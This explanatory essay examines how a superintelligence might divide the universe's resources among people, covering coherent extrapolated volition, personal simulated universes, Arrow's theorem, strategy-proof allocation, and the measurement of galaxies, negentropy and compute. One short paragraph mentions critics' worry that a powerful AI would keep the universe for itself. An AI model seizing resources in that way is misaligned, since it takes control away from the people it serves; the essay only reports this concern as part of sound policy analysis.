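# What people must still decide together when a superintelligence divides resources among them

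## What does it mean to divide resources instead of combining values?

A division scheme is a plan for a superintelligence to give each person control of a share of the universe's resources, to use as he or she likes. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. The idea of division comes from writing on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on the goals people want them to have. A better-known plan in the field is for the AI to find out what everybody values, combine the answers into one goal, and pursue it. Division schemes appeal to writers who doubt that anyone can combine values well or fairly.

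### Why one goal seems necessary

An AI that serves one person can, in principle, learn that person's wishes and act on them, but an AI that serves everyone runs into conflicts that learning can't remove. If Ann wants a valley to stay wild and Ben wants a town in it, even leaving the valley alone is a decision, and it favors Ann. A system powerful enough to rearrange planets would meet such conflicts everywhere, so its designers seem to need a rule that ranks outcomes on everyone's behalf. Aggregation is any procedure, such as an election, that turns many people's preferences or values into one collective choice or ranking.

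*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) splits aligning an AI with humanity into three problems: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the combination. Yampolskiy thinks combining the values is the hardest. He infers from centuries of moral philosophy that any combination will probably sacrifice some people's interests. In support, he cites research on voting, including work by Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

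A common recipe for aggregation uses utility functions. A person's utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the person prefers. The AI multiplies each person's numbers by a weight, adds the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. For people 1 to n, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it chooses the outcome x that makes

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

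as large as possible. The trouble lies in the weights. One person's numbers have no natural unit: doubling all of them describes exactly the same preferences, yet it doubles that person's pull on the total. Somebody must first put everyone on a common scale, and sensible scales disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben score three uses of the valley.

| | Wilderness | Farmland | Town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
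| Ann's scores | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's scores | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total if both people's scores run from 0 to 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Total if each person spreads 100 points in the same proportions | 91 | 62 | 47 |

Farmland wins on the 0-to-10 scale and wilderness wins on the 100-point scale, even though neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind and each scale applies the same formula to both. *Gains from trade*, a forum post about how to split the benefits of a bargain, describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, that sought a single way to resolve negotiations or merge rival moral theories. A weighted sum looked like the right form for an answer, but every way of setting the weights had problems, and the post calls the one with the most good properties "a very silly one". The researchers learned a good deal about how hard the problem was but solved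 very little of it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known attempt to supply the single goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment, proposed it in 2004. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines it roughly as having the AI do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would do this only to the extent that most of these improved people would want the same things.

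The word "extrapolated" refers to this improvement. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would have asked for it had she known. The same reasoning extends to more serious cases, such as a man who wants revenge on another family but would drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

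"Coherent" refers to combining people's extrapolated wishes. After extrapolation, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, the field's stock example of a powerful system with a worthless goal, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. According to Arbital, the AI should therefore prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, not even survival, the most likely explanation would be that the designers had picked a silly method of extrapolation. CEV also differs from a majority vote because a few people with a strong wish can outweigh many with a weak one. For example, a small group that hates cruelty to animals could prevent it if hardly anyone else gets much out of the cruelty.

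Part of CEV's appeal is political. Arbital suggests that people who disagree about how the world should go might still agree, before anyone knows the result, to have an AI compute what they would all want, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiment settle it. The article does not recommend CEV for the first powerful AI, because the terms in the definition are too complicated and the chance of getting them right at the first attempt is too small.

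Arbital also records the objection that people want different things, so whoever chooses how to combine their wants is really deciding what the AI will do. The article replies that some choices are still less overbearing than others, and that doing what everyone would predictably agree on is about the least overbearing option. This is a fair answer to a builder who concludes that he might as well take the world for himself, but it doesn't change the fact that somebody picked the procedure.

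The forum post *CEV-inspired models* shows how much there is to choose by trying to turn CEV into steps a machine could follow. The AI works out what each person would choose in a range of hypothetical situations. Sometimes the choices go in a circle, as when someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI then computes how that person would resolve the circle if asked. The post openly glosses over some technical difficulties in getting from these choices to a utility function for each person. The AI then puts all the functions on a common scale and adds them. The procedure therefore ends in the weighted sum, and how to set the scale is still an open question.

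If people's extrapolated wishes conflict over what should become of a distant star system, an AI that stays out of it in effect sides with those who wanted the place untouched. People sharing a pizza can choose their own toppings because each has a slice, but nobody yet has a share of the galaxies. A division scheme would have the AI hand out shares first, so that people could then decide what to do with their own.

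### Equal shares with trade

An early version of the idea appeared in an online exchange about value aggregation. One participant suggested dividing the universe into equal parts, one per person, and optimizing each part for its owner's preferences, with trade between the parts. The participant called this a "lower bound" for the aggregation problem. Equal division is possible whatever people value, and on this view it would greatly improve on the present world even if their values had little in common. A more sophisticated way of combining values would be worth using only if it did better than equal division.

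The trade matters because people care about what happens outside their own share. Suppose Ann strongly objects to Ben clearing the forests in his part. She can offer him some of her own matter, or promise to build something in her part that he would like to exist, if he leaves the trees standing. They will agree whenever Ann can offer something that Ben values more than clearing the forests and that she values less than keeping them. Each consults only their own preferences, so nobody has to weigh Ann's wishes against Ben's on a common scale, which is the step where the weighted sum failed.

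Others in the exchange doubted that everyone would gain. An altruist wants things to go well in every part of the universe. Altruists who are willing to punish selfishness might give selfish people a reason to behave better. But if selfish people vastly outnumber these altruists, most of the universe goes to uses that the altruist thinks poor, and she may not see the result as an improvement.

The answer to this discussed a harsher case, a person whose chief wish is that certain other people suffer. Such a person could lose from equal division, because his intended victims would live better with shares of their own, and his new power over his own share might not make up for that. But according to the answer, no human being is like this. Human preferences were said to differ only within a range common to the species, so someone who professes a desire far outside that range probably does not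 really have that desire. The answer gave no evidence for this claim, which matters a lot because if even a few people are spiteful in this way, equal division is no longer an improvement for everybody.

Another reply questioned whether the number of persons would stay fixed. In the future most people might be parts of larger persons, which would make it hard to say who gets a share. Someone answered that the resources would be divided once, permanently, among the people alive now, or more exactly among the goals they would have on reflection. Later mergers would then make no difference, as long as people remain distinct until the AI arrives. Under this scheme, anyone who comes into existence after the division gets only what an existing holder chooses to pass on.

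### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy assumes that some method will extract each person's values accurately, and he sets aside the question of how a computer should represent them. He says these assumptions free him from worrying about misaligned AI. The only remaining problem is how to combine people's values, and he proposes to avoid it by giving people simulated worlds.

Each person would live in what Yampolskiy calls an individual simulated universe, a computer-generated world that seems as real to the senses as the physical one. An AI would keep adjusting it to that person's extrapolated wishes. Residents might be software copies of people, or biological people whose bodies robots look after. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they could forget that they were in a simulation. Inside, a person could be a king, a slave or a villain. The world need not be fair or free of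 pain, and the other characters could be simulations with no inner life. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes.

The first benefit Yampolskiy lists is that a resident would not have to compromise, even on small details. There could also be an undo button for actions the resident regretted, and if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside it. People who wanted company could visit other universes, or share one by agreeing on values that suited them all. A shared universe would fit each of them a little less closely, and he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

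He acknowledges several weaknesses. Some people may want to stop others from living as they choose, and may try to hack other universes or the physical world that houses the computers. He expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people have moved out of it, but he leaves securing the machinery to future work. He is also concerned about the superintelligence that would serve as an "operating system" for the physical world and allot resources to the universes so that they do not conflict. Nobody knows how living in a fake world would affect people's minds, and any measure of how well a universe suits its resident would be hard to design and easy to abuse.

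The operating system looks like the most serious item on that list. It needs rules for how much computing power each universe gets and what counts as sabotage. Residents could disagree about these rules as sharply as about anything else, and their private universes give them no way to settle the disagreement.

He concludes that personal universes are strictly superior for all possible agents except those who value making other agents' alignment worse. The same exception came up in the earlier exchange. He describes no trade between universes. Someone who cares about what happens in a stranger's universe can visit if the stranger agrees, but cannot buy protection for anything in it, as Ann could for Ben's forests.

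The idea of division returned in 2025 and 2026, in debates about whether people now living might own galaxies. Some argued that an AI that followed its company's written rules and the law could preserve today's property rights far into the future. Critics answered that whoever controlled the AI would push the other owners aside, or that the AI would keep the universe for itself.

### The founding choices

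Any division scheme leaves five founding choices that people must make together because they bind everyone who holds a share. Three sisters dividing their mother's estate would face all five. They have to agree on the resource, which includes the house and the savings, but perhaps also the debts, the letters and the right to publish her diaries. They need a baseline for measuring gains and losses, which means deciding whether the money one of them received for her wedding counts against her now, and what each will get if the talks break down. They need a division rule that sets who gets how much and whether a sister may sell her part to a stranger. They need enforcement rules that prohibit all of them from doing certain things afterwards, such as blocking the shared driveway, and somebody has to enforce those rules. Finally, they need an amendment rule that sets how, if at all, they can reopen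 the settlement if an unknown brother turns up.

Mathematicians have worked out good procedures for parts of this. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of Abraham and Lot in the Book of Genesis, who share a piece of land by having one person divide it and the other choose. This works for land or cake, which can be cut anywhere, but not for a diamond ring. Before using any procedure, people must decide which notion of fairness they want, and mathematics cannot decide that for them, as Quanta Magazine (2016) explains. Should a Chagall go to the child who loves art, or should the children sell it and split the money? Should the child who is deep in debt get more than the others? If the sisters cannot agree, they can turn to courts and inheritance law, but people dividing up the universe might have neither.

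Supporters of division claim that it minimizes the contested choices that people must make together. People have to agree on five matters, but after that Ann doesn't have to persuade Ben about religion, art, raising children or what to do with a billion years. Under aggregation, all of those questions would affect the single goal that the AI pursues for everyone.

The opposing claim is that division only hides the contested choices. People who disagree about whether animals matter will disagree about whether animals get shares. A ban on cruelty in every share is a moral judgment that binds everyone, and so is a decision to have no ban. On this view, the objection that Arbital records against CEV also applies to division, because whoever chooses how to divide resources has already decided much of what the AI will do.

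## Is a division rule itself a way of aggregating preferences?

Formally it is, even if the rule pays no attention to what anybody wants. In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, a social choice function is any rule that picks one feasible option for each combination of preferences people might have. In an election the options are candidates. In a division they are allocations, and an allocation is a full list of who gets what. Write R₁ to Rₙ for the preferences of n claimants and x₁ to xₙ for the bundles of resources they receive. A division rule f then has the form

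f(R₁, …, Rₙ) = (x₁, …, xₙ)

The rule takes everybody's preferences and produces one collective choice, the allocation on the right, so it meets the definition of aggregation. But rules of this form differ greatly in how much they use those preferences, so meeting the definition is less informative than it seems.

### Ten near and ten far star systems

A and B have to divide 10 star systems near Earth and 10 far from it. A values each near system at 3 and each far one at 1, and B does the reverse. We assume for now that each cares only about their own systems, and that they can split a system if necessary.

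The simplest rule gives each person half of each kind. A receives 5 near and 5 far systems, worth 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 to A, and B's half is also worth 20 to B. The rule produces this allocation whatever A and B want, so it is a social choice function only in the trivial sense that a constant function is a function. Nobody needs to know their preferences, and neither can gain by lying about them.

It is also wasteful. If A trades 5 far systems for 5 of B's near ones, A has all 10 near systems and B has all 10 far ones, and each share is worth 30 to its owner.

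To get both of them to 30, a rule or a market has to respond to what they want. Suppose B's tastes change to match A's. B will no longer trade a near system for a far one, so A is back at 20. A's tastes and claim on the systems haven't changed, but A is worse off because of what B now wants. An efficient division is therefore collective in a way that the equal split isn't.

### Fairness without a common scale

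Economists have two tests of an allocation that don't require comparing A's numbers with B's. An allocation is efficient if no other feasible allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle than their own. The equal split is envy-free, since the bundles are identical, but it isn't efficient, because the swap makes both people better off. Giving everything to A is efficient, because any change would leave A worse off, but B would envy A. The allocation after the swap is efficient, and it is also envy-free, because A values A's systems at 30 and B's at 10, while B values B's systems at 30 and A's at 10.

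One way to find such an allocation is competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same amount of play money, which can only buy the resources. An auctioneer announces a price for each kind of resource, and people say what they would buy. The auctioneer then raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything left over, and looks for prices at which people want to buy exactly what there is. If A and B start with 10 tokens each, the price is one token per system, and A buys the near ones and B the far ones. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary auction works similarly.

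Nobody envies anyone else at these prices, because people with equal budgets could have bought each other's bundles. The result is also efficient. Suppose another allocation were better for A and no worse for B. A's new bundle would have to cost more than 10 tokens, or A would have bought it, and B's would have to cost at least 10. Together they would cost more than 20 tokens, but the 20 systems cost exactly 20, so no such allocation is possible.

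Efficiency and envy-freeness still leave many divisions open, including two alternatives to the swap:

| | A's bundle | B's bundle | Worth to A | Worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap | 10 near | 10 far | 30 | 30 |
| Plan P | 10 near, 2 far | 8 far | 32 | 24 |
| Plan Q | 8 near | 2 near, 10 far | 24 | 32 |

All three pass both tests. Under Plan P, for instance, B values A's bundle at 16 and B's own at 24. The market would arrive at Plan P if A started with four times as much money as B. Equal incomes rule that out, but the argument for equal incomes has to come from outside the market. John Nash's bargaining solution would also choose among these divisions, but someone must first decide what A and B get if they fail to agree.

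### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem is often taken to show that aggregation cannot work, yet it did nothing to stop A and B from reaching a good division. Arrow was asking for more than a choice. He wanted a social welfare function, which takes everybody's preferences and returns a ranking of all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking has to be transitive, so that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. In the version given by Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, the theorem covers any finite group of two or more people and any set of three or more options. No social welfare function can satisfy all of these conditions:

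- Unrestricted domain: the function works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how x ranks against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

The standard proof shows that the first three conditions imply a dictator. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, x ranks above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. A group that can get its way on one pair of options against unanimous opposition is decisive on every pair. Any decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. The whole population is decisive by the weak Pareto condition, so we can keep shrinking the group until only one person, the dictator,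 remains.

Each step of the proof relies on people having particular combinations of preferences, and in a division problem some of those combinations can't occur. If A always wants more star systems, A will never rank 5 near systems above 6 near ones. If A is also selfish in the technical sense, A is indifferent between any two allocations that give A the same bundle, however much they differ for B. Arrow thought his result applied directly to private goods, which one person holds and others don't, but Le Breton and Weymark explain that a flaw in his original statement of the theorem misled him. Whether the theorem still holds when people are selfish was therefore an open question, which economists had to work through case by case.

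### Impossibility with selfish claimants

The early answer for public goods, which everybody shares, was discouraging. In *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979) showed that Arrow's result still holds with three or more public goods even if everyone's preferences meet economists' usual assumptions: people want more of every good, their preferences have no sudden jumps, and they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two.

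*Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals* (Bordes and Le Breton, 1989) reaches almost the same conclusion for private goods and selfish people. If there are two or more goods, people have the usual kind of preferences, and allocations that give somebody nothing are excluded, then any ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

That proviso allows an odd escape. Le Breton and Weymark describe a ranking for two people, due to Kim Border, that sorts allocations into four tiers. In the top tier both people have something. Next come allocations in which only A has something, then those in which only B does, and last the one in which neither does. B's preferences determine the order within the top tier, and in each of the two middle tiers the preferences of the person who has something do. B gets their way whenever both people have something,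 but isn't quite a dictator, because B would rather be the only one with resources than have A be the only one, and the ranking puts A's case higher. With a fixed stock of goods there is no best allocation, because moving more to B is always an improvement as long as A keeps something, but taking everything from A drops the allocation two tiers.

Fixing the stock of resources doesn't rule out a dictator either, at least among allocations that give everyone some of every good. If four or more people each receive one of an equal number of indivisible objects, such as planets, and care only about which one they get, the other conditions again produce a dictator. Kalai and Ritz (1980), in *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions*, worked out which families of selfish preferences allow a nondictatorial ranking, and found that the answer is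 the same for any number of people above one.

One exception arises when all claimants are certain to have identical tastes. A ranking can then put the equal split first, order everything else as one particular person likes, and still satisfy Arrow's conditions for a fixed stock. But this is not an attractive model of fairness, and identical tastes are an odd assumption for a division scheme, which is meant for people who want different things.

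The results are more mixed for rules that only choose allocations and don't rank them. For these rules, a consistency requirement replaces transitivity: if some options disappear and the chosen one is still available, the rule must go on choosing it. Le Breton and Weymark report that Arrow's conditions, translated in this way, still conflict in many economic settings but are compatible in some. A division scheme has to choose only once, from one stock of resources, so this requirement may hardly matter to it. The equal split avoids the conflict because it need not be efficient, and efficiency is the counterpart of the Pareto condition.

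### More information about what people want

A planner might still want the full ranking, for example to choose a second-best allocation if the best one turns out to be impossible. Arrow's independence condition is the obvious one to relax, because it prevents the planner from using nearly everything it knows. In the star-system example, the planner could use the fact that A prefers the swap to the equal split, but not the fact that A would give up three far systems for one near system.

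Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, asked how much more the planner needs to know. They kept the rule against comparing one person's welfare with another's, but added information about indifference curves, which connect the bundles a person likes equally well. There is still a dictator if the planner learns only the rates at which people would trade one good for another at the two allocations being compared. Knowing the curves over all the bundles that could come from the resources used in the two allocations doesn't help either, if the ranking has to cover every possible stock of resources. Knowing a stretch of the curve around each person's bundle is enough to avoid a dictator, but no ranking that respects weak Pareto can then treat everyone alike, however long the stretch.

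Fixing one benchmark bundle in advance and measuring everybody against it does work. For each person, we find the multiple of the benchmark that they like exactly as much as their actual bundle, and we rank allocations by the lowest multiple anyone has. Suppose the benchmark is all 20 star systems. The equal split gives A half of the benchmark, so A's multiple is 0.5. After the swap, A's 10 near systems are worth 30 to A, the same as 7.5 near and 7.5 far systems, which are three quarters of the benchmark, so A's multiple is 0.75. B's multiples are the same as A's, so the swap scores 0.75 and the equal split 0.5. Doubling all of A's numbers would leave both scores unchanged. The method breaks independence because the ranking depends on how A feels about 7.5 near and 7.5 far systems, a bundle that neither allocation contains.

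The choice of benchmark matters, however. Plans P and Q change places when the benchmark changes:

| Benchmark | Lowest multiple under Plan P | Lowest multiple under Plan Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 near, 1 far | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 near, 1 far | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 near, 2 far | 3.4 | 4.6 |

A benchmark heavy in near systems favors A, because A values it highly and so seems to own less of it. Fleurbaey and colleagues leave the choice of benchmark open, suggesting that it could be the total stock or reflect some idea of equity. People who disagree about equity may therefore disagree about the benchmark.

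Fleurbaey and Maniquet's *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011) also starts by relaxing independence, and develops the idea into a general theory of just allocation. Their approach leads to absolute priority for the worst-off person, so even a tiny gain for that person outweighs any loss to people who have more. Many people would reject a priority that strong, so it seems fair to call it a drawback of relaxing independence, even though doing so avoids a dictator.

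### Rules that reward lying

A rule that responds to preferences has to learn them, and if it asks people, they may lie. Suppose the equal-income market uses the preferences that A and B report, and A, who really values near systems at 3 and far ones at 1, claims to value near ones at 1 and far ones at 2. Far systems then cost twice as much as near ones. A can afford all the near systems plus 2.5 far ones, and B can afford only 7.5 far ones. If B also tells the mirror-image lie, each gets the systems the other wanted.

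| | A receives | B receives | Really worth to A | Really worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | 10 near | 10 far | 30 | 30 |
| Only A lies | 10 near, 2.5 far | 7.5 far | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| Both lie | 10 far | 10 near | 10 | 10 |

When both lie, each ends up with half of what the equal split would have given them, unless they can trade again afterwards.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz showed that, for two people and two goods with a wide enough range of possible preferences, no strategy-proof rule is always efficient and always leaves both people at least as well off as they started. *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* (Serizawa 2002) extended the result beyond two people and two goods.

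Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that even without the promise that nobody loses, every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two people is dictatorial, so the same person always gets everything. Schummer, in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains*, found that this holds even for a class of linear preferences, the kind A and B have, with a fixed value for each system.

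Zhou conjectured that with three or more people, any efficient and strategy-proof rule must have someone who always gets nothing. Kato and Ohseto (2002) found counterexamples for groups of four or more, but these do little to help a division scheme. Division is attractive mostly because it guarantees everyone a share, and Serizawa and Weymark showed in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees* that an efficient and strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee everyone a minimum share, however small the minimum.

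A scheme can instead give people no reason to lie but be somewhat wasteful. A and B could start from the equal split and swap near systems for far ones, one for one, as long as both want to. Neither gains by lying, and with their current tastes, each reaches 30. But if B valued near systems at 2 and far ones at 1, both would want near systems and they wouldn't swap. The fixed rate would prevent them from trading one near system for 2.5 far ones, which would benefit both.

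These theorems concern rules that rely on people's reports of their preferences. An AI that knew everyone's values accurately, as Yampolskiy assumes, could run the equal-income market on the true preferences without asking, so nobody could gain by lying. The claimants would then have to trust the AI's account of what they want, even where it differs from their own, which makes extracting their values part of the division rule.

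### Collective choices that division avoids

When claimants are selfish, division doesn't require a common ranking of whole worlds. The equal-income market picks one allocation and leaves the others unranked. Division also doesn't require comparing welfare between people. If B declared that far systems were worth 3,000 and near ones 1,000, B would still buy the same 10 far systems, whereas maximizing the plain sum of scores would give B everything.

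People must still choose the rule itself, and that choice is not purely technical. A prefers Plan P to the swap, B prefers Plan Q, and no theorem establishes that incomes should be equal or that avoiding waste matters more than discouraging lies. Requiring efficiency, in particular, brings back aggregation in the ordinary sense, because each person's share then depends on what the others want. Even a simple equal split requires the claimants to agree on what they are splitting. In the conclusion to their book, Fleurbaey and Maniquet say that a precise account of fair allocation must first define which goods are available and whether they are private or public.

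Dividing resources no longer avoids the need to rank worlds when people care about what happens in others' shares. Suppose C wants the far systems left wild, and B plans to strip them for energy. The swap between A and B benefits both of them but harms C, and the market price doesn't reflect C's loss. Because C has preferences about the whole allocation, B's share is something like a public good. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that such cases belong with public goods, which they leave for later work. Kalai and colleagues had already found that Arrow's result holds for public goods. C could still offer B part of C's own share to leave the systems alone, as Ann did for Ben's forests. But if a million people feel as C does, each has a reason to let the others give up part of their shares instead.

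## What counts as a resource, and how is one measured against another?

An instruction to give everyone an equal share doesn't determine a division until the claimants have a list of what they are sharing and a way to compare the items. Suppose Ann and Ben are to share 60 tonnes of hydrogen and 60 tonnes of iron. Hydrogen sells for 3 tokens a tonne and iron for 1, because hydrogen releases energy when it fuses and iron doesn't. Each row of this table shows an equal division by one measure.

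| Equal by | Ann gets | Ben gets | Tonnes (Ann, Ben) | Market value (Ann, Ben) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 60 hydrogen | 60 iron | 60, 60 | 180, 60 |
| Market value | 40 hydrogen | 20 hydrogen, 60 iron | 40, 80 | 120, 120 |
| Fusion energy | 30 hydrogen | 30 hydrogen, 60 iron | 30, 90 | 90, 150 |

Market value reflects what people would give up for each thing, but prices change, so people who choose it as their measure must also choose a date. For example, matter falling into a black hole can release more energy than fusion does, and iron works as well as hydrogen. If somebody built a power plant that worked this way, the prices of iron and hydrogen might become equal, and Ann's 40 tonnes would then be worth only a third of the stock.

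Ann and Ben could avoid all this by each taking 30 tonnes of hydrogen and 30 tonnes of iron, since identical bundles are equal by any measure. That doesn't work for stars and planets, because a star cut into eight billion pieces is no longer a star, and the same is true of a planet. If everyone instead owned a tiny fraction of every star, each star's eight billion co-owners would have to decide together what to do with it, which is the kind of joint decision that division was supposed to make unnecessary.

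### Galaxies as units

Writers on this subject often count in galaxies. *If the stars were given out today*, an essay on dividing the stars in proportion to present wealth, uses an estimate of 20 billion galaxies within reach, each with about 100 billion stars. An equal split among 8 billion people would give each person 2.5 galaxies, or 250 billion stars. But galaxies vary enormously in size, so a fair count has to use a standard galaxy, which makes mass the measure again.

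The forum post *On owning galaxies* argues against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies, and its readers debated what owning a galaxy could mean. One asked whether King Charles owns England, and thought the debate would go better if people said "legally entitled to" instead of "own". Another view in the discussion was that controlling a galaxy means deciding what it computes once machines have converted its matter into something useful.

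Two galaxies of the same size can also differ in value because of where they are. The universe is expanding, so a probe that reached the farthest galaxies within range could never send anything back to Earth. Someone who wants to exchange ideas with the rest of civilization would place little value on such a galaxy, but someone who wants solitude might not mind the distance.

One forum estimate from 2026 priced an average galaxy at $250 to $25,000 invested in today's stock market. The upper figure is the value of everything people now own, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure is 1 percent of that, based on a guess that if galaxies sold for less, some later government would call the sale unfair and reverse it. Both figures assume that people bid with the unequal wealth they have now.

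A claim to a distant galaxy is useless to someone who can't send anything there. The matter and energy near the Sun must therefore count as resources too, and so must an early place in the launch queue, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Dividing the Earth's land equally would give each person about 1.8 hectares, but the climate can't be divided that way. People who want to go on living much as humans do now might also refuse to trade a house by the sea for any number of galaxies. Choosing the baseline includes deciding whether present owners keep their houses.

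### Does usable energy buy a longer life?

Negentropy, short for negative entropy, is a physical measure of resources that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. It is the difference between the most entropy (roughly, disorder) a system could have and the entropy it has now. A hot star in a cold sky has a lot of negentropy. Once everything is at the same temperature, there is none left, and no engine or computer can run.

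Computers use up negentropy when they erase information. By a result known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T gives off at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule of energy pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of empty space today, it pays for 100 times as many. A joule is therefore a poor unit for comparing how much thinking two shares can support. Negentropy is better, because erasing a bit uses at least one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

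*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 forum post, objects on moral grounds to the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of advanced AI goes unusually well and some people end up buying other people's galaxies. The post argues that this inequality would mostly concern length of life, since extra luxuries soon stop mattering much but extra years may not. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the negentropy of one, so their owner would live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The post therefore proposes forbidding people to sell the resources that determine how long they live.

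If someone has N bits of negentropy and uses r bits per year of experience, they can live for N/r years, so doubling N doubles their lifespan. But this assumes that one person can use the whole stock. Galaxies in different clusters will eventually lose contact with each other. If someone owns a thousand scattered galaxies and doesn't gather their matter before then, the galaxies can support a thousand separate copies of the owner, each living about as long as the owner of one galaxy. Whether that is a thousand times as good as owning one galaxy depends on how people value copies.

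The rate r also differs between people. A mind running on efficient hardware might use far less negentropy per year than a human body with a garden and a heated house. If both get the same amount, the person who keeps a body dies sooner. Equal lifespans would require giving that person more, which many others might see as catering to an expensive taste.

### Computing power and AI designs

*Compute As Money* (2025) suggests that after AI reaches human level, computing power may be like gold or oil, scarce and traded in units at volatile prices. It may also be a capital good, which people use to produce more and so build up an advantage. Dividing compute equally only requires counting units if it is like oil, but if it is more like capital, when people receive it also matters, because someone who gets the same amount ten years late may never catch up.

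A reader of *On owning galaxies* thought that shares in future compute would make more sense as property than physical galaxies, but mentioned a difficulty that seems to count against the idea. People could run many computations at once and use up their matter fairly early, or save it for fewer computations that would last much longer. If Ann and Ben each own a galaxy, Ann can use hers early while Ben saves his, but if they own shares of a common pool of compute, somebody has to set the schedule for both of them.

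The same amount of compute is also worth more to whoever has better software. If Ann's AI needs a tenth as many operations as Ben's to do the same work, she can get ten times as much work out of the same hardware. This is a reason to count AI systems as resources, although people who regard some AI systems as claimants would object to handing them out as property.

Designs, proofs and recipes are different because any number of people can use one at once. If Ann has the blueprint for an excellent solar panel, Ben can have a copy and she loses almost nothing, so cutting it in half or giving it to only one of them would be wasteful. The hard part is supplying the resources to discover it. In one forum discussion, someone speculated that the best design for producing happiness might take a tenth of the universe's computing power to find, and be twice as good as anything that could be found with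 the resources of one galaxy. Another participant doubted that any physical object was so hard to design. If such designs exist, each holder of resources would prefer that the others supply the computing power for the search, and the holders would need some joint arrangement to provide it.

### Splitting the Sun's output

Sunlight is easier to divide than galaxies because one watt is much like another. Under a scheme that a forum writer sketched in 2026, each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, but no part of the Sun itself. That share is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 2,000 times the power humanity uses now. Anyone could collect up to that amount for free. A company whose panels collected more would have to rent other people's unused shares, and the state would match the company with the cheapest on offer. Cheating would be difficult because large solar panels are hard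 to hide.

Few people could use so much power themselves. One reader suggested letting people commit their slices to projects they liked, such as making Mars habitable, without renting the slices out first.

Even for a resource as uniform as sunlight, the list needs more entries. Panels close to the Sun cast shadows on panels farther out, so the value of a slice depends on who has which orbit. The writer also noticed that the scheme doesn't protect the sunlight falling on Earth, and suggested heavy fees for blocking it. Dividing the Sun's current output doesn't settle whether anyone may take the Sun apart to save its hydrogen for later.

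### Dworkin's desert-island auction

Ronald Dworkin proposed letting people's bids determine what each thing is worth, so that nobody has to choose a measure in advance. In a 1981 essay on equality, he imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who agree that nobody has a prior right to anything there. They want to divide the island equally even though it has only a few good fields and one best beach.

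Their auction works like the equal-income market that A and B used for star systems. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to use as play money. The auctioneer lists every item for sale as a lot. If somebody wants only part of a field, that part becomes a separate lot. Once every lot has exactly one buyer, anyone may change their bids or ask for different lots, which restarts the auction. As Williams and Otsuka explain in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the auction ends only when nobody wants to repeat it.

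The result should be envy-free or, in Dworkin's terms, pass the envy test. He took the idea from the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, according to an *Editors' Note* in a journal that published one of the replies to him. Dworkin saw that passing the test wasn't enough. If someone traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and gave each person the same amount of both, nobody would envy anybody, but a person who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain. If an AI turned all the matter within reach into computers and gave everyone an equal number, Ann, who wanted a wild planet, would have a similar complaint.

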